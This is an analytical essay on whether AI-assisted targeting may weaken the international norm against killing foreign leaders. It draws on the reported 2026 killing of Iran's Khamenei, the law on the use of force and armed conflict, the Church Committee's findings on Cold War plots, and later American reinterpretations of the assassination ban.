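# Will AI-enabled targeting erode the norm against killing foreign leaders?

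## What is the norm against killing foreign leaders, and is it law?

The norm against killing foreign leaders is the expectation that a state will not deliberately kill another country's head of state or government, whatever else it does to that country. On 28 February 2026 Israel, with American intelligence support, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in an air strike on his compound in Tehran, and both governments publicly celebrated the killing. Two days later, the scholars Sophie Duroy and Luca Trenta noted in *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?* (2026) that neither country had directly killed a sitting head of state before.

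The operation reportedly drew on AI analysis of surveillance data, which raises the question of whether software that makes leaders easier to find will also make governments more willing to kill them, and other governments more willing to tolerate it. Being able to find a leader in his own capital is a capability, while killing him violates the norm. The norm erodes more slowly, through a lasting decline in the stigma and consequences that follow a violation. Neither a new capability nor a single killing proves that this has happened.

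### Terms

A foreign leader here means another country's head of state or head of government. Khamenei was one. General Qassem Soleimani, whom the United States killed in a drone strike in Baghdad in January 2020, was a senior Iranian commander but not a leader in this sense.

Assassination is the deliberate killing of a particular person for political reasons. The victim need not hold office. In *Executive Order 12333 and Assassination* (1989), a memorandum for the Department of the Army that shaped American doctrine, the US Army lawyer Hays Parks gave the example of Georgi Markov, a Bulgarian defector whom Bulgarian agents killed in London in 1978 with a poisoned umbrella tip. Lawyers disagree about whether the word also covers strikes in wartime. Ken Watkin, formerly the Canadian forces' chief legal officer, observed in Articles of War's *State Practice in Assassination* (2024) that international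 law does not define it.

States prefer the term "targeted killing" for the planned killing of a named person, usually one they call a combatant or a terrorist. The standard definition, which *Article 51 Self-Defence Against Individuals* repeats, covers premeditated lethal force by a state against a specific person who is not in its custody. The American drone strike on the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri in Kabul in 2022 is a typical case. The strike on Khamenei would also fit the definition, but Guiora, a former Israeli military adviser quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How does US-Israeli strategy of decapitation fit into international law?*, considered it closer to assassination because Khamenei led a state.

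Leadership decapitation means killing or capturing the leaders of a state or armed group to weaken, coerce or destroy it. At the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, American aircraft bombed a compound, Dora Farms, because intelligence indicated that Saddam Hussein was there, but he survived. The term applies whether or not the operation is legal.

A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct whose breach brings stigma, whether or not a legal rule states it. In September 1990 the US defense secretary, Dick Cheney, dismissed the air force's chief of staff, Michael Dugan, for saying openly that a war with Iraq should aim at Hussein. Dugan had broken no treaty, but his government did not want to be seen targeting Hussein. A few months later it bombed the places where Hussein might have been.

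If the norm were eroding, American officials might shift from denying that they had targeted a foreign leader to openly praising the killing of one. After US aircraft bombed Muammar Qaddafi's compound in Libya in 1986, Secretary of State George Shultz insisted that Qaddafi had not been a direct target. After Khamenei's death, President Trump praised the killing on social media. This contrast is relevant evidence of erosion, but two statements forty years apart do not establish a lasting change.

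AI-enabled targeting is the use of machine learning to find, identify, track or strike a target, whether or not a person decides on the strike. In a decision-support system, software sorts intelligence and proposes targets or plans, and people decide. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The remote-controlled machine gun that reportedly killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2020 allegedly had AI assistance. If it did, the killing was a case of AI-enabled targeting, but the gun was not an autonomous weapon if a distant operator chose the target.

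### The legal rules

No general treaty simply forbids killing foreign leaders. Several rules bear on it, and they protect different people in different places.

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids member states to use force against "the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". The rule protects states, in peace and war. It protects leaders indirectly, because a strike on a leader in his own country is also a use of force against that country. The Charter allows force that the Security Council authorises and force used in self-defence. Governments that kill people abroad usually invoke self-defence, but its scope is contested. Parks's memorandum listed three grounds on which the United States claims it: an actual attack, an imminent attack, and a "continuing threat", which is a much looser standard than the other two.

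Human rights law protects leaders as individuals. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits arbitrary killing and gives presidents the same protection as anyone else. *General Comment 36*, issued in 2018 by the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, interprets this duty as covering people abroad whose lives a state's military activity affects in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. On that interpretation, Israel owes the duty to a person it bombs in Tehran. The right continues in wartime, but the committee accepts that killing in line with the law of armed conflict is generally not arbitrary. It makes a large exception for states that commit aggression, which it says violate the right to life of the people they kill.

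The law of armed conflict governs who and what a belligerent may attack once a war exists. It applies to both sides, whoever started the fighting. Belligerents may attack combatants at any time, even when those combatants are asleep in a headquarters far from the front. They may not target civilians, except while those civilians are taking a direct part in the hostilities. High office does not protect a person from attack or make him a lawful target, and having done terrible things does not make him a target either.

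This body of law also contains the rule that people most often mean when they call wartime assassination illegal. Article 23(b) of the regulations annexed to the 1907 *Convention Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* prohibits treacherous killing. The statute of the International Criminal Court, as quoted in the University of Nottingham's *Killing or wounding treacherously individuals belonging to the hostile nation or army*, lists the same act as a war crime. The rule covers everyone on the enemy side, from ordinary soldiers to heads of state, but it bans only treacherous methods of killing. The US Army interprets it in its manual as a ban on assassination, on declaring an enemy an outlaw whom anyone may kill, and on offering rewards for an enemy "dead or alive". A surprise attack is not in itself treacherous. In Parks's account, the American fighters that ambushed Admiral Yamamoto's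 aircraft in 1943 did nothing treacherous, and by the same reasoning, firing a missile at a compound from a marked military aircraft is not treacherous either.

Parks wrote in a footnote that a civilian head of state who commands the armed forces "may be a lawful target", but that "as a matter of comity such attacks generally have been limited". Comity is the courtesy that states extend to one another without a legal duty. Parks, whose memorandum did much to loosen the American position, thus also recorded a restraint that went further than the law. Watkin also describes the norm as especially strong for enemy heads of state, even when the law would have allowed an attack on them.

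The *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of Crimes Against Internationally Protected Persons*, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1973, covers heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers, along with family members who accompany them, but only when they are "in a foreign State". States that join must make murdering or kidnapping such people a crime, and must either prosecute suspects found on their territory or extradite them. Sir Michael Wood explains in his introductory note to the convention that its drafters were responding to a run of kidnappings and killings of diplomats, rather than leaders, including West Germany's ambassador to Guatemala. The convention had 168 parties by May 2008, but Wood still judged it more symbolic than practical. It did not cover Khamenei because he died in his own country, though it would have covered him on a state visit.

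The American ban on assassination is a domestic rule. It is section 2.11 of *Executive Order 12333*, a presidential instruction to the executive branch and the latest in a series that began in the 1970s. The ban binds people who work for or act on behalf of the US government and places no obligation on other states. Section 2.12 also bars intelligence agencies from taking part indirectly. The order does not define assassination. Under section 3.5 it gives no one any rights, so a foreign leader could not rely on it in court. The executive can also reinterpret its own order, and Just Security's *Khamenei's Killing and the Perilous Death of the Assassination Ban* (2026) recounts how successive administrations did so.

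### A legal rule or a political one?

In *Does International Law Prohibit the Assassination of State Leaders?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Margot Donzé, a doctoral student in law at the London School of Economics, examines the claim that Khamenei's killing eroded the international norm against assassination. She concludes that positive international law, the law states have made by treaty or custom, contains no general rule against killing state leaders. The African Union's founding treaty is rare in mentioning assassination expressly. Customary law makes a leader's person inviolable, but the International Court of Justice and the drafters of the 1973 convention qualified that protection with the words "when abroad". At home, a leader has to rely on the rules that protect his state.

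Duroy and Trenta replied in a comment the next day that they had never claimed otherwise. They argued that a separate legal rule would add little, because killing a state official outside an armed conflict almost always breaks existing rules on force, sovereignty or human rights. By "norm" they meant, as scholars of international relations do, a shared expectation that shapes what states do and brings stigma on those that break it. Law adds to the stigma, and state practice shapes how governments read the law. As evidence of this expectation, they cited research on how differently governments had reacted to the killing of terrorist suspects and of Soleimani, a state official.

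The two sides largely agree on the law but disagree about whether the expectation ever covered all leaders. Donzé tentatively suspects that it did not, and that international law has best protected the leaders of capitalist liberal democracies and done less for anyone whom others could label a communist, a terrorist or a tyrant. If she is right, Khamenei's death continued an old pattern of unequal protection, and talk of erosion overstates the change. The American record partly contradicts this view. American officials denied at the time that they were trying to kill Qaddafi and Hussein, even though both were about as reviled in Washington as any leaders of their era. The officials would have had little reason to deny it if the norm had permitted such killings, so the denials suggest that tyrants had less protection, but still had some.

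### Was Khamenei a lawful target?

In Just Security's *Was Targeting Ayatollah Khamenei and Other Iranian Leaders Lawful?* (2026), Marko Milanovic and Michael Schmitt both conclude that Khamenei was a lawful target under the law of armed conflict, but for different reasons. Schmitt holds that a formally designated commander-in-chief who regularly exercises command over campaigns and individual operations belongs to the armed forces and is therefore a combatant. Holding the title is not enough, so the British monarch, who also has it, is not a target. Khamenei, however, had reportedly ordered an attack on US forces in 2020 and the deployment of Iran's Quds Force to Syria from 2011. Milanovic regards a leader who is not on the military's rolls as a civilian who loses protection from attack while taking a direct part in hostilities, for example by deciding what to strike and when.

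Milanovic's argument is hard to apply to a first strike, because a civilian can be targeted only while he participates in hostilities, and it is hard to participate in hostilities before they begin. Israel can answer that it was already in a long-running armed conflict with Iran, in which Khamenei repeatedly took part. The United States cannot easily say that, since its own conflict with Iran began with the strikes of 28 February. The two authors suggest, in what they call a novel argument, that an attacker might be allowed to treat someone as a participant if he will almost certainly be directing operations within minutes. They also point out that the same reasoning would cover a surprise strike on an American president or an Israeli prime minister.

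William Usher, a former CIA officer, rejects the conclusion in *Killing Khamenei* (2026). He argues that Khamenei was not a field commander, and that if constitutional command of the armed forces makes a person a combatant, then Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping are combatants too. He adds that the strike would have to be justified under the laws of a war that the strike itself started. His first objection is slightly off target, because Milanovic and Schmitt require a leader to make actual military decisions, not just hold a constitutional title. This hardly matters in practice, because many heads of government make such decisions in wartime.

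Aurel Sari had already addressed much of the second objection in Verfassungsblog's *Killing Khamenei* (2026), where he responded to Duroy and Trenta's suggestion that the killing fell outside an armed conflict. On the dominant view, the law of armed conflict governs even the first shot, because the duty to verify a target arises before anyone fires. The Israeli strike on the compound was probably not the first shot anyway, since cyber operations and American Tomahawk missiles appear to have preceded it. Sari's argument seems stronger than Duroy and Trenta's, but it does not fully support the American position under Milanovic's reasoning, because showing that the law applied does not show that Khamenei was taking part in hostilities when the missiles arrived.

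None of this makes the attack on Iran lawful, and Milanovic, Schmitt and Sari all regard it as a breach of the Charter. But the law of armed conflict can permit a strike within an unlawful war, because the rules on whether a state may use force are separate from the rules on how it fights. Suppose one state invades another without justification and its pilots bomb an enemy headquarters, killing a general. The invasion is illegal, and the invading state bears responsibility for it, including the general's death, but the bombing is not a war crime. If the pilots bomb a school instead, that is a further wrong on top of the invasion. Lawyers keep the two sets of rules separate because soldiers would have less reason to spare civilians if everything they did already counted as a crime. Some worried that the Human Rights Committee's position on aggression would weaken this incentive, but *The Right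 to Life and the Jus ad Bellum* (2022) examines and rejects that concern.

On 3 March, during the war on Iran, Israel reportedly struck an office of the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that elects the supreme leader, to disrupt the choice of a successor. Milanovic and Schmitt thought the attack was likely unlawful on the facts available, because they could not see how clerics casting votes were taking part in hostilities.

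The *Just Security* article on the death of the assassination ban challenges a different claim by Milanovic and Schmitt, that the focus on assassination is misplaced. The article leaves the law of armed conflict to others but calls the strike a textbook assassination because its purpose was to bring about regime change or collapse, not merely to disrupt military command. Both claims can be true, since whether someone is a lawful target under the law of armed conflict depends on what that person does, while the article defines assassination by the attacker's purpose. But purpose is an awkward test in wartime because, as Watkin points out, nearly all killing in war serves a political end. The test is better at distinguishing a violation of the political norm from an ordinary strike on a commander than at distinguishing lawful strikes from unlawful ones.

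### How to recognise erosion

If the norm is mainly political, the evidence of whether it is eroding has to come from states' conduct rather than legal analysis. Duroy and Trenta look for increasingly routine violations, thinner justifications and weaker reactions. They also treat concealment as a sign that the norm still has force, and emulation by other states as a danger to it.

- How often states kill foreign leaders, or openly try to. Killings of generals and militants belong in a separate count, even if they prepare the ground. Frequency is also the sign that AI could most easily distort: if leaders become easier to find, killings may rise while the stigma stays where it was.
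- Whether the killer admits it. A government that hides its part expects to pay something if others find out. By this measure the secret American plots against Fidel Castro violated the norm without doing much to erode it.
- What justification the killer gives. A strained claim of self-defence still concedes that the act needs a legal excuse, and other governments can rebut it. A claim that the dead man was evil concedes nothing of the kind.
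- How other states react, in words, sanctions or broken ties. After Soleimani's death France, Germany and the United Kingdom issued a joint statement on regional stability that did not mention the killing. Silence is hard to read, since allies may keep quiet out of dependence and not approval.
- Who copies it. The telling case would be a state that had previously held back and that now kills a foreign leader and cites the precedent. Weaker evidence is already in circulation: Watkin quotes a former American intelligence official who imagined India's prime minister looking at other countries' targeted killings and asking "Why not us?" That was an outsider's guess about a Sikh activist's murder in Canada, in which India denied any part, and the victim was not a head of state.

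## Why did states mostly refrain from killing each other's leaders?

### From acceptance to condemnation

Ancient states treated killing an enemy leader as one tool of policy. The *Arthashastra*, an Indian treatise on statecraft from about the second century BCE, covers *gudayuddha*, or clandestine war. A commentary that Watkin quotes in Articles of War describes this as getting what one wants without a battle, usually by assassinating the enemy. Al Majalla's *Assassinations and international relations after the US-Iran War* (2026) recounts that Rome bribed the advisers of Viriathus, a troublesome leader in Hispania, to murder him, and that the Byzantine Empire later used assassins against Bulgarian leaders.

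In Renaissance Italy, the Venetian government commissioned assassinations. In 1513 a friar named John of Ragusa offered its security committee, the Council of Ten, to kill the Ottoman sultan for 500 ducats, the king of Spain for 150 and the pope for 100. Air Mail's *Day of the Assassins*, a review of Michael Burleigh's history of political murder, estimates that the council succeeded in two assassinations a year on average between 1415 and 1525, or more than 200 in total. Rose's *Homeland of Poisons* reports at least 34 state-sponsored poisoning attempts in the council's archives between 1400 and 1755. If poison was the favoured method, as the review also claims, the two figures are hard to reconcile. Neither figure shows how many targets were rulers, but the friar's price list suggests that rulers were not off limits.

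Lawyers began to condemn assassination around 1600. According to *Assassination and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Alberico Gentili, an Italian jurist who taught at Oxford, condemned inciting subjects to kill their sovereign, attacking an individual enemy secretly or treacherously, and openly attacking an unarmed enemy away from the battlefield. The paper adds that the early jurists wanted to preserve public order and keep sovereigns and generals reasonably safe. Hugo Grotius, writing in 1625, and Emer de Vattel, writing in 1758, were more permissive. Both allowed a soldier to slip into the enemy's camp and kill his target there, and condemned only killers who betrayed the victim's trust. The modern ban on treacherous killing preserves this distinction.

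### Ward Thomas's account

Ward Thomas, a political scientist at the College of the Holy Cross, wrote the account of the norm on which Watkin, Duroy and Trenta all draw. In *Norms and Security* (2000), he asked why the norm seemed to prevail over other ethical demands, such as proportionality in war. Governments that would send tens of thousands of conscripts to their deaths were unwilling to kill the one man who had started the war. A rule meant to reduce suffering would probably favor killing him over sending the conscripts to die. Thomas argued that certain ideas and interests had both supported the norm since the seventeenth century.

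The restraint drew first on ideas about sovereignty. Writing in Verfassungsblog, Donzé traces leaders' special status to the European idea that a king had two bodies, his own mortal one and the body politic he personified. On that view, a foreigner who murdered a king attacked the dignity of the state. He also damaged trust between sovereigns and invited disorder at home. Rulers still thought of themselves as warriors, and their sense of honour also counted against using poison and hired killers. Later, as states began to raise mass armies, people came to see war as a public contest that large bodies of men should settle in the open, and killing by intrigue as cheating.

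The argument from interest is that the norm favoured powerful states. Few states could afford a great army, but almost any ruler could have afforded to hire Brother John, so a rule that allows battles and forbids assassination favours whoever wins battles. The great powers had the most say over the rules, and this one strengthened their position while making war and large-scale intervention look legitimate by comparison. Thomas (2001), in *Another tool against terror*, applied the point to the United States a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September. He called assassination a "weapon of the weak" and argued that an open society was both more exposed to it and probably worse at it. In his view, abandoning the norm to get rid of Saddam Hussein would put an existing American advantage at risk.

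Thomas's argument explains why great powers would promote the norm better than it explains why they would obey it. A state that benefits from everyone else's restraint can gain more by secretly cheating, and the United States did roughly that during the Cold War. The argument also implies that the norm depends on assassination remaining a technique that takes few resources, so that the weak can use it. In 2000, Thomas already suspected that terrorism and guerrilla warfare were undermining the norm, because armies were less useful against them. His logic also implies that if killing a leader takes satellites, strike aircraft and a large intelligence service, the strong have the advantage in assassination too, and much less reason to want it forbidden.

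### How rare were such killings?

Foreign states killed only ten leaders between 1875 and 2004, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Assassinating Sovereigns and American Foreign Policy* (2020). The figure comes from Archigos, a dataset that Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza introduced in *Introducing Archigos*. The dataset lists whoever actually held power in each of 188 countries, with or without a formal title. It covers 3,025 spells in office, so ten killings would be about one for every 300 spells. The Duke post does not name the ten, and the dataset's summary tables have no category for leaders killed by a foreign state, so the count presumably depends on someone's reading of individual cases and is best treated as approximate.

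The count leaves out failed plots, and probably also most killings in which a foreign government worked through local people. Goemans and colleagues record a removal as foreign only if another state intervened directly, for example by invading. They treat coups as domestic even where another country was known or thought to have orchestrated them, as with the overthrow of Mohammad Mossadegh in Iran and Salvador Allende in Chile. The count is therefore decent evidence that states rarely killed foreign leaders directly, but poor evidence that they rarely wanted them dead.

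### The Cold War plots

The most detailed public record of such wishes is the Church Committee's *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975). The committee, a Senate panel chaired by Frank Church, heard more than 75 witnesses and examined alleged American involvement in assassination plots in five countries. It found that American officials had initiated plots to kill Patrice Lumumba of the Congo and Fidel Castro of Cuba, and that neither plot succeeded.

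In August 1960, while Lumumba was prime minister, CIA director Allen Dulles cabled the agency's Congo station that Lumumba's removal "must be an urgent and prime objective". The Congolese president dismissed Lumumba on 5 September, and the army's chief of staff seized power nine days later. The CIA still thought Lumumba could return to power, and at the end of September it sent an officer to the Congo with poison, but no one administered it. Lumumba's Congolese enemies captured him in December and killed him in January 1961, and the committee found no evidence that the United States had taken part in the killing. He had been out of office for four months by then, so a strict count of sitting leaders would exclude him in any case.

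The CIA plotted to kill Castro from 1960 to 1965. Poison cigars, an exploding seashell and a contaminated diving suit never left the laboratory. The agency got further with American gangsters, who apparently delivered poison pills to Cuba, and with a Cuban code-named AM/LASH, who was willing to carry out the killing himself. CIA officers gave AM/LASH a pen rigged to inject poison on 22 November 1963, the day President Kennedy was shot.

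In the committee's other cases, Washington supported local conspirators. Dissidents ambushed and killed Rafael Trujillo, the dictator of the Dominican Republic, in May 1961. American officials had given them three pistols and three carbines but later refused their request for machine guns. The evidence conflicted on whether the officials had meant any of the weapons they supplied for the killing. South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, was killed in a generals' coup in November 1963. The United States had backed the coup, but the committee concluded that American officials had neither wanted nor suggested his death. In the fifth case, plotters shot General René Schneider, the commander of Chile's army, during a kidnapping attempt in 1970. The CIA was then trying to provoke a coup to keep Allende from the presidency.

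The Soviet Union went further in 1979, when its special forces killed Afghanistan's leader, Hafizullah Amin, at the start of an invasion. No Soviet equivalent of the committee's report exists, so comparing the two superpowers would probably make the Soviet record look better than it was.

### The Church Committee and the American ban

The committee condemned assassination "short of war" as incompatible with American principles, international order and morality. It accepted that the Cold War explained the plots but not that it excused them. Of the men in the five cases it examined, only Castro had posed a physical threat to the United States, and only during the missile crisis of October 1962. The plots against him had begun two years earlier, and no policymaker proposed killing him during the crisis.

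The Church Committee's *Recommendations* add practical arguments, many of them from people who had run covert operations. Richard Helms, a former CIA director who had been involved in one of the plots, testified that a democracy can hardly keep an assassination secret. He also asked who would replace the dead leader. After Diem's death, he said, South Vietnam had a "revolving door of prime ministers" when it most needed a strong government. Senator Church suggested, and Helms agreed, that a country claiming the right to kill foreign leaders invites others to claim it too. Kennedy had reportedly made the same point: "We can't get into that kind of thing, or we would all be targets."

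Helms in 1972 and William Colby, a later director, in 1973 had already banned assassination by the CIA, but future directors could reverse the ban, so the committee wanted a law. The draft bill printed with the Church Committee's *Epilogue* would have made it a federal crime to kill a foreign official abroad because of his political views, actions or statements, or to attempt or conspire to do so. Conspirators would have faced up to life in prison. The bill protected members of insurgent movements, political parties and unrecognised governments as well as heads of state. The committee drafted it this broadly because Lumumba was out of office during most of the plot against him and Trujillo held no formal post in his last years.

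The exceptions were also broad. The bill did not protect officials of a country against which the United States had declared war or sent forces into hostilities under the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on the president's use of troops without a declaration of war. It would have been unclear whether the bill covered the killing of a leader in the first strike of a war. When some witnesses asked about a future Hitler, the committee answered that a president has a limited constitutional power to act in a grave emergency, but would have to disclose what he had done so that Congress could judge it. The committee also declined to rule out support for dissidents trying to overthrow a tyrant, although three of its five cases had arisen from such support.

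Congress never passed the bill. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the Ford administration had pressed the committee not to publish its report. The administration also thought the proposed law too restrictive. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, called the idea of such a law an "act of insanity and national humiliation", according to Just Security. In February 1976 President Ford instead issued Executive Order 11905, which barred government employees from engaging in "political assassination" or conspiring to do so. President Carter's order of 1978 dropped the word "political". President Reagan's Executive Order 12333, of 1981, kept Carter's ban and added the clause against indirect participation. None of the three orders contained the bill's definitions or its criminal penalties.

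### What held states back?

Four explanations for this restraint recur in this history: moral stigma, fear of retaliation, the need for someone to negotiate with, and inability to find and reach the target. They are hard to separate because a government that holds back rarely has only one reason.

The clearest evidence of stigma would be a state refusing to carry out a killing that it could have carried out. Britain came close to such a case in 1939, when its military attaché in Berlin offered to shoot Hitler with a sniper's rifle. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, replied that Britain had not reached the stage "when we have to use assassination as a substitute for diplomacy". The attaché evidently thought he could do it, so access was not the obvious obstacle. But Halifax's answer could have reflected either moral distaste or a hope of still negotiating with Hitler, and it implied that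 a later stage might come. During the war, British secret services drew up plans to kill Hitler, though none was carried out. If stigma influenced the refusal in 1939, it was not strong enough to prevent this planning once diplomacy had failed.

The secrecy of the Cold War plots counts as evidence of stigma by Duroy and Trenta's test, but governments also conceal things to avoid reprisals or trouble with their own voters. Secrecy alone therefore cannot show whether leaders were acting on principle, and even Kennedy's own words leave his motives unclear. The day before Trujillo's death, he cabled the American representative in the Dominican Republic that the United States could not condone assassination "as a matter of general policy". In the same cable, he promised to recognise the dissidents if they killed Trujillo and set up a government. The Church Committee could not decide whether the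 cable reflected principle, fear of exposure, or both.

The choice of targets is consistent with a fear of retaliation. Every plot the committee examined involved a country without great military or political strength, and the committee reported none against a Soviet leader. The Soviet Union likewise killed the leader of a poor neighbour that it was already invading. European history also gave governments reason for caution. A Lawfare review of a history of assassination recounts that after a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in 1914, Vienna went to war with Serbia without proof that the Serbian state was responsible. When Czech agents trained in Britain killed the SS general Reinhard Heydrich in 1942, the Germans took savage reprisals. Still, the CIA kept trying to kill Castro for more than two years after the missile crisis, although he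 had a nuclear-armed protector. The choice of targets may also reflect access as much as fear, because the leaders of weak states may simply have been easier to reach.

Fear of the consequences may also have faded over time. *Assassination an increasingly uninhibited instrument of power*, a study by the French defence ministry's research institute, IRSEM, finds that most of the political and diplomatic consequences of the assassinations it examines diminish with time until decision-makers can disregard them. Those cases are not a sample of killings of heads of state, which might have more serious consequences.

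Of the four reasons, the need for a negotiating partner is the hardest to find in the Cold War record. In the autumn of 1963 an American envoy was exploring an accommodation with Castro while CIA officers were arranging to give AM/LASH his poison pen. The prospect of talks did not stop them, although the officers and the envoy may not have known of each other's work. There is clearer evidence of a related worry about who would succeed a leader. In May 1961 Kennedy approved a policy of not initiating Trujillo's overthrow until Washington knew what government would follow, and the CIA tried to call off the dissidents plotting to kill him because the United States was not ready for the aftermath. The dissidents replied that the assassination was their own affair.

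Inability mattered in some cases. Castro survived because the plots failed, and Lumumba spent the autumn of 1960 under United Nations guard, where the poison did not reach him. But inability cannot explain centuries of restraint, because people with far fewer resources than a state reached leaders quite often. Watkin notes that historians call the years from 1880 to 1914 a golden age of assassination, mostly because of anarchists and revolutionaries. American citizens killed four of their own presidents. The Archigos dataset records 24 leaders who lost power to assassins acting without outside support. States had the narrower difficulty of finding a killer who could get close and whom nobody could trace back to them, a problem lone fanatics did not have.

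The same dataset gives a rough indication of how states treated foreign leaders they could easily reach. Of the 72 leaders whom another state deposed, 39 went into exile, 16 went to prison and 16 suffered no punishment. Only one was killed within a year of losing power. This suggests that lack of opportunity was not the only reason states refrained from killing leaders. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because states seldom have much to gain from killing a leader who has already lost his country.

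The record therefore rules out the simplest versions of two explanations, stigma and inability. The United States tried to kill Castro despite the stigma, and Halifax turned down a shot at Hitler that his own attaché thought possible. About ten deaths and a handful of plots, most of them from the one country that opened its files, are too few to show how much each of the four explanations matters.

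The most useful cases for judging AI's effect are those in which a government was willing to kill a foreign leader but could not reach him. Castro is the clearest example, and his case shows that the kind of access matters. He often spoke in public, so the CIA could find him, but it struggled to get an assassin close to him whom it could disown. Better surveillance would have helped an American president bomb Castro, but it would not have let the president deny responsibility afterwards.

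## How did the restraint weaken before the 2026 Iran war?

President Ford's order of 1976 banned assassination without defining it, so his successors could keep the ban while changing what it covered. They did so repeatedly between 1984 and 2003, usually because they wanted a particular person dead or wanted to help people who did. This history draws mostly on the American record because the United States had an explicit ban to debate and has since declassified part of that debate.

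### Arguments about intent

*Death by Reinterpretation* (Trenta, 2021) gives the most detailed account of the early changes. In the mid-1980s the CIA was arming Afghan rebels, and some of its officers wanted to supply sniper rifles for use against Soviet generals. The agency's lawyers objected that it would be hard to claim such rifles had any purpose except assassination. By one account William Casey, the director, told them to call the weapons hunting rifles and said the Afghans could decide what to hunt. The agency delivered the rifles. On this reasoning, American help with a killing broke the ban on assassination only if an American had explicitly intended the killing.

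Casey also wanted to train Lebanese teams to attack terrorists after the bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut in October 1983. His deputy, John McMahon, answered that the president would have to lift the ban first, because otherwise the CIA would take the blame. Casey asked the agency's chief lawyer, Stanley Sporkin, to find a legal way to do it. Sporkin concluded that the ban did not apply to counterterrorism, and that a killing counted as assassination only if the victim was a head of state. In March 1985 a car bomb intended for a Lebanese cleric missed him and killed about 80 other people. Trenta attributes the bombing to a CIA-trained team, while *Killing norms softly* (Quinn and Banka, 2018) describes it as the unapproved act of a prospective contractor. Reagan then withdrew the authorisation.

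Sporkin's opinion exempted terrorists from the ban but not heads of state. A year later, the United States bombed a head of state's home.

### Qaddafi, 1986

The raid on Libya followed a bombing at a Berlin discotheque that killed American soldiers. A month before that bombing, Secretary of State Shultz said of Qaddafi at a White House meeting that American forces should "plaster him and his military targets", though after the raid he denied that Qaddafi had been a direct target. The joint chiefs of staff opposed bombing the compound where Qaddafi lived because of the risk to civilians, but Reagan overrode them. According to Trenta, the White House official Oliver North delayed the raid to get fresher intelligence on Qaddafi's whereabouts. That delay is hard to explain if the aim was only to hit a headquarters, because the building's location was fixed.

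In public, officials described the strike as an attack on a building. When a congressman asked how bombing a leader's living quarters could be anything but an assassination attempt, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger replied that "living quarters" was a loose term and that the target was a command-and-control building, according to Just Security. The White House had also prepared a statement in case Qaddafi died, describing his death as a fortunate by-product of self-defence.

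Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that a head of state has no immunity from attack while at a proper military target. He also argued that the raid was self-defence under the UN Charter against a continuing pattern of attacks, and that killing in self-defence is not assassination. The second argument went much further, because it removed the protection Sporkin had left to heads of state. A government that regarded a foreign leader as a sponsor of terrorism could now attack him without, in its own view, breaching the ban.

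Two senators, Robert Dole and Jeremiah Denton, went further and proposed a bill that would have openly authorised killing a head of state personally involved in terrorism. It died in committee. Trenta takes the proposal as a sign of how weak the ban had become. The bill's failure suggests that Congress was more willing to tolerate an unacknowledged attempt on a leader's life than to vote to authorise one.

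### Parks and Noriega, 1989

In a 1989 memorandum for the Department of the Army, Hays Parks turned these arguments into general guidance. He concluded that the ban did not cover open or clandestine military force against legitimate targets in war, or peacetime force against people who posed an immediate threat to American citizens or national security "as determined by competent authority". He cited the Libyan raid as an example of self-defence against a continuing threat. He thought that how far up or down a terrorist organisation such attacks could reach was a question of policy, not law. In his view, the president could lawfully order an airstrike if capturing a dangerous person put American forces at too much risk.

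According to Parks, the ban was originally meant to stop individual agents or agencies from acting on their own against foreign officials, and to make clear that the United States did not condone assassination. On that reading, the ban mainly restrained rogue agents rather than presidents who decided to use force. The Church Committee had wanted to bind presidents too, except in wars and grave emergencies.

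Covert support for coups got its own exception in the same year. After a coup against Manuel Noriega of Panama failed, CIA director William Webster sought more freedom to help plotters whose plans might lead to a leader's death. William Barr, then head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, completed a new interpretation of the assassination ban after ten government lawyers reviewed the earlier orders and files. The CIA could now help plotters even if it knew they would use whatever force they needed to subdue their opponents, and had to withdraw only if it learned explicitly that they meant to assassinate someone. American support for the 1963 coup in South Vietnam might have passed this test, since the Church Committee found that officials had backed the coup without wanting Diem dead.

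The exception did little to help the plotters in Panama. In December 1989 the United States invaded, and American forces took Noriega to Florida to face drug charges.

### Hussein, 1991 and 2003

Cheney explained his dismissal of General Dugan in 1990 by saying that the government never talked about targeting individual foreign officials, a rule that governed what officials said rather than whom the military attacked. In the air campaign that followed, the United States attacked command-and-control buildings, including those the leadership used, on the same theory as in Libya. Brent Scowcroft, then the national security adviser, later said in a television interview that the United States did not do assassinations, but conceded that the administration had set out to kill Hussein if it could.

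The 2003 strike on Dora Farms stretched the theory further. In 1991 planners could say that they had a list of military buildings and that Hussein might be in one of them, but the United States bombed Dora Farms only because he was reported to be there. President Bush's televised announcement that night still referred to selected targets of military importance and did not say that Hussein was one of them. The legal case was better than in 1986 because Hussein commanded an army that the United States was about to fight, although whether the war itself was lawful is a separate question.

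The denials show how little the norm still constrained American officials, who could try to kill a foreign leader as long as they described the target as a place. Nobody learned whether other governments would have accepted that description, because Qaddafi and Hussein survived the strikes. American and Israeli intelligence could not pinpoint Qaddafi in 1986, and the report that placed Hussein at Dora Farms appears to have been wrong. In both cases, poor information was a bigger obstacle than the assassination ban.

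### How killing named people became routine

According to Quinn and Banka, only Israel ran a continuing programme of targeted killing before September 2001. The Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman, whom Just Security cites, counts more than 2,300 such operations since Israel's founding, mostly against people who did not work for states. In July 2001 US Secretary of State Colin Powell expressed "distress and opposition" to the Israeli killings, and the American ambassador said his government was clearly on record against them.

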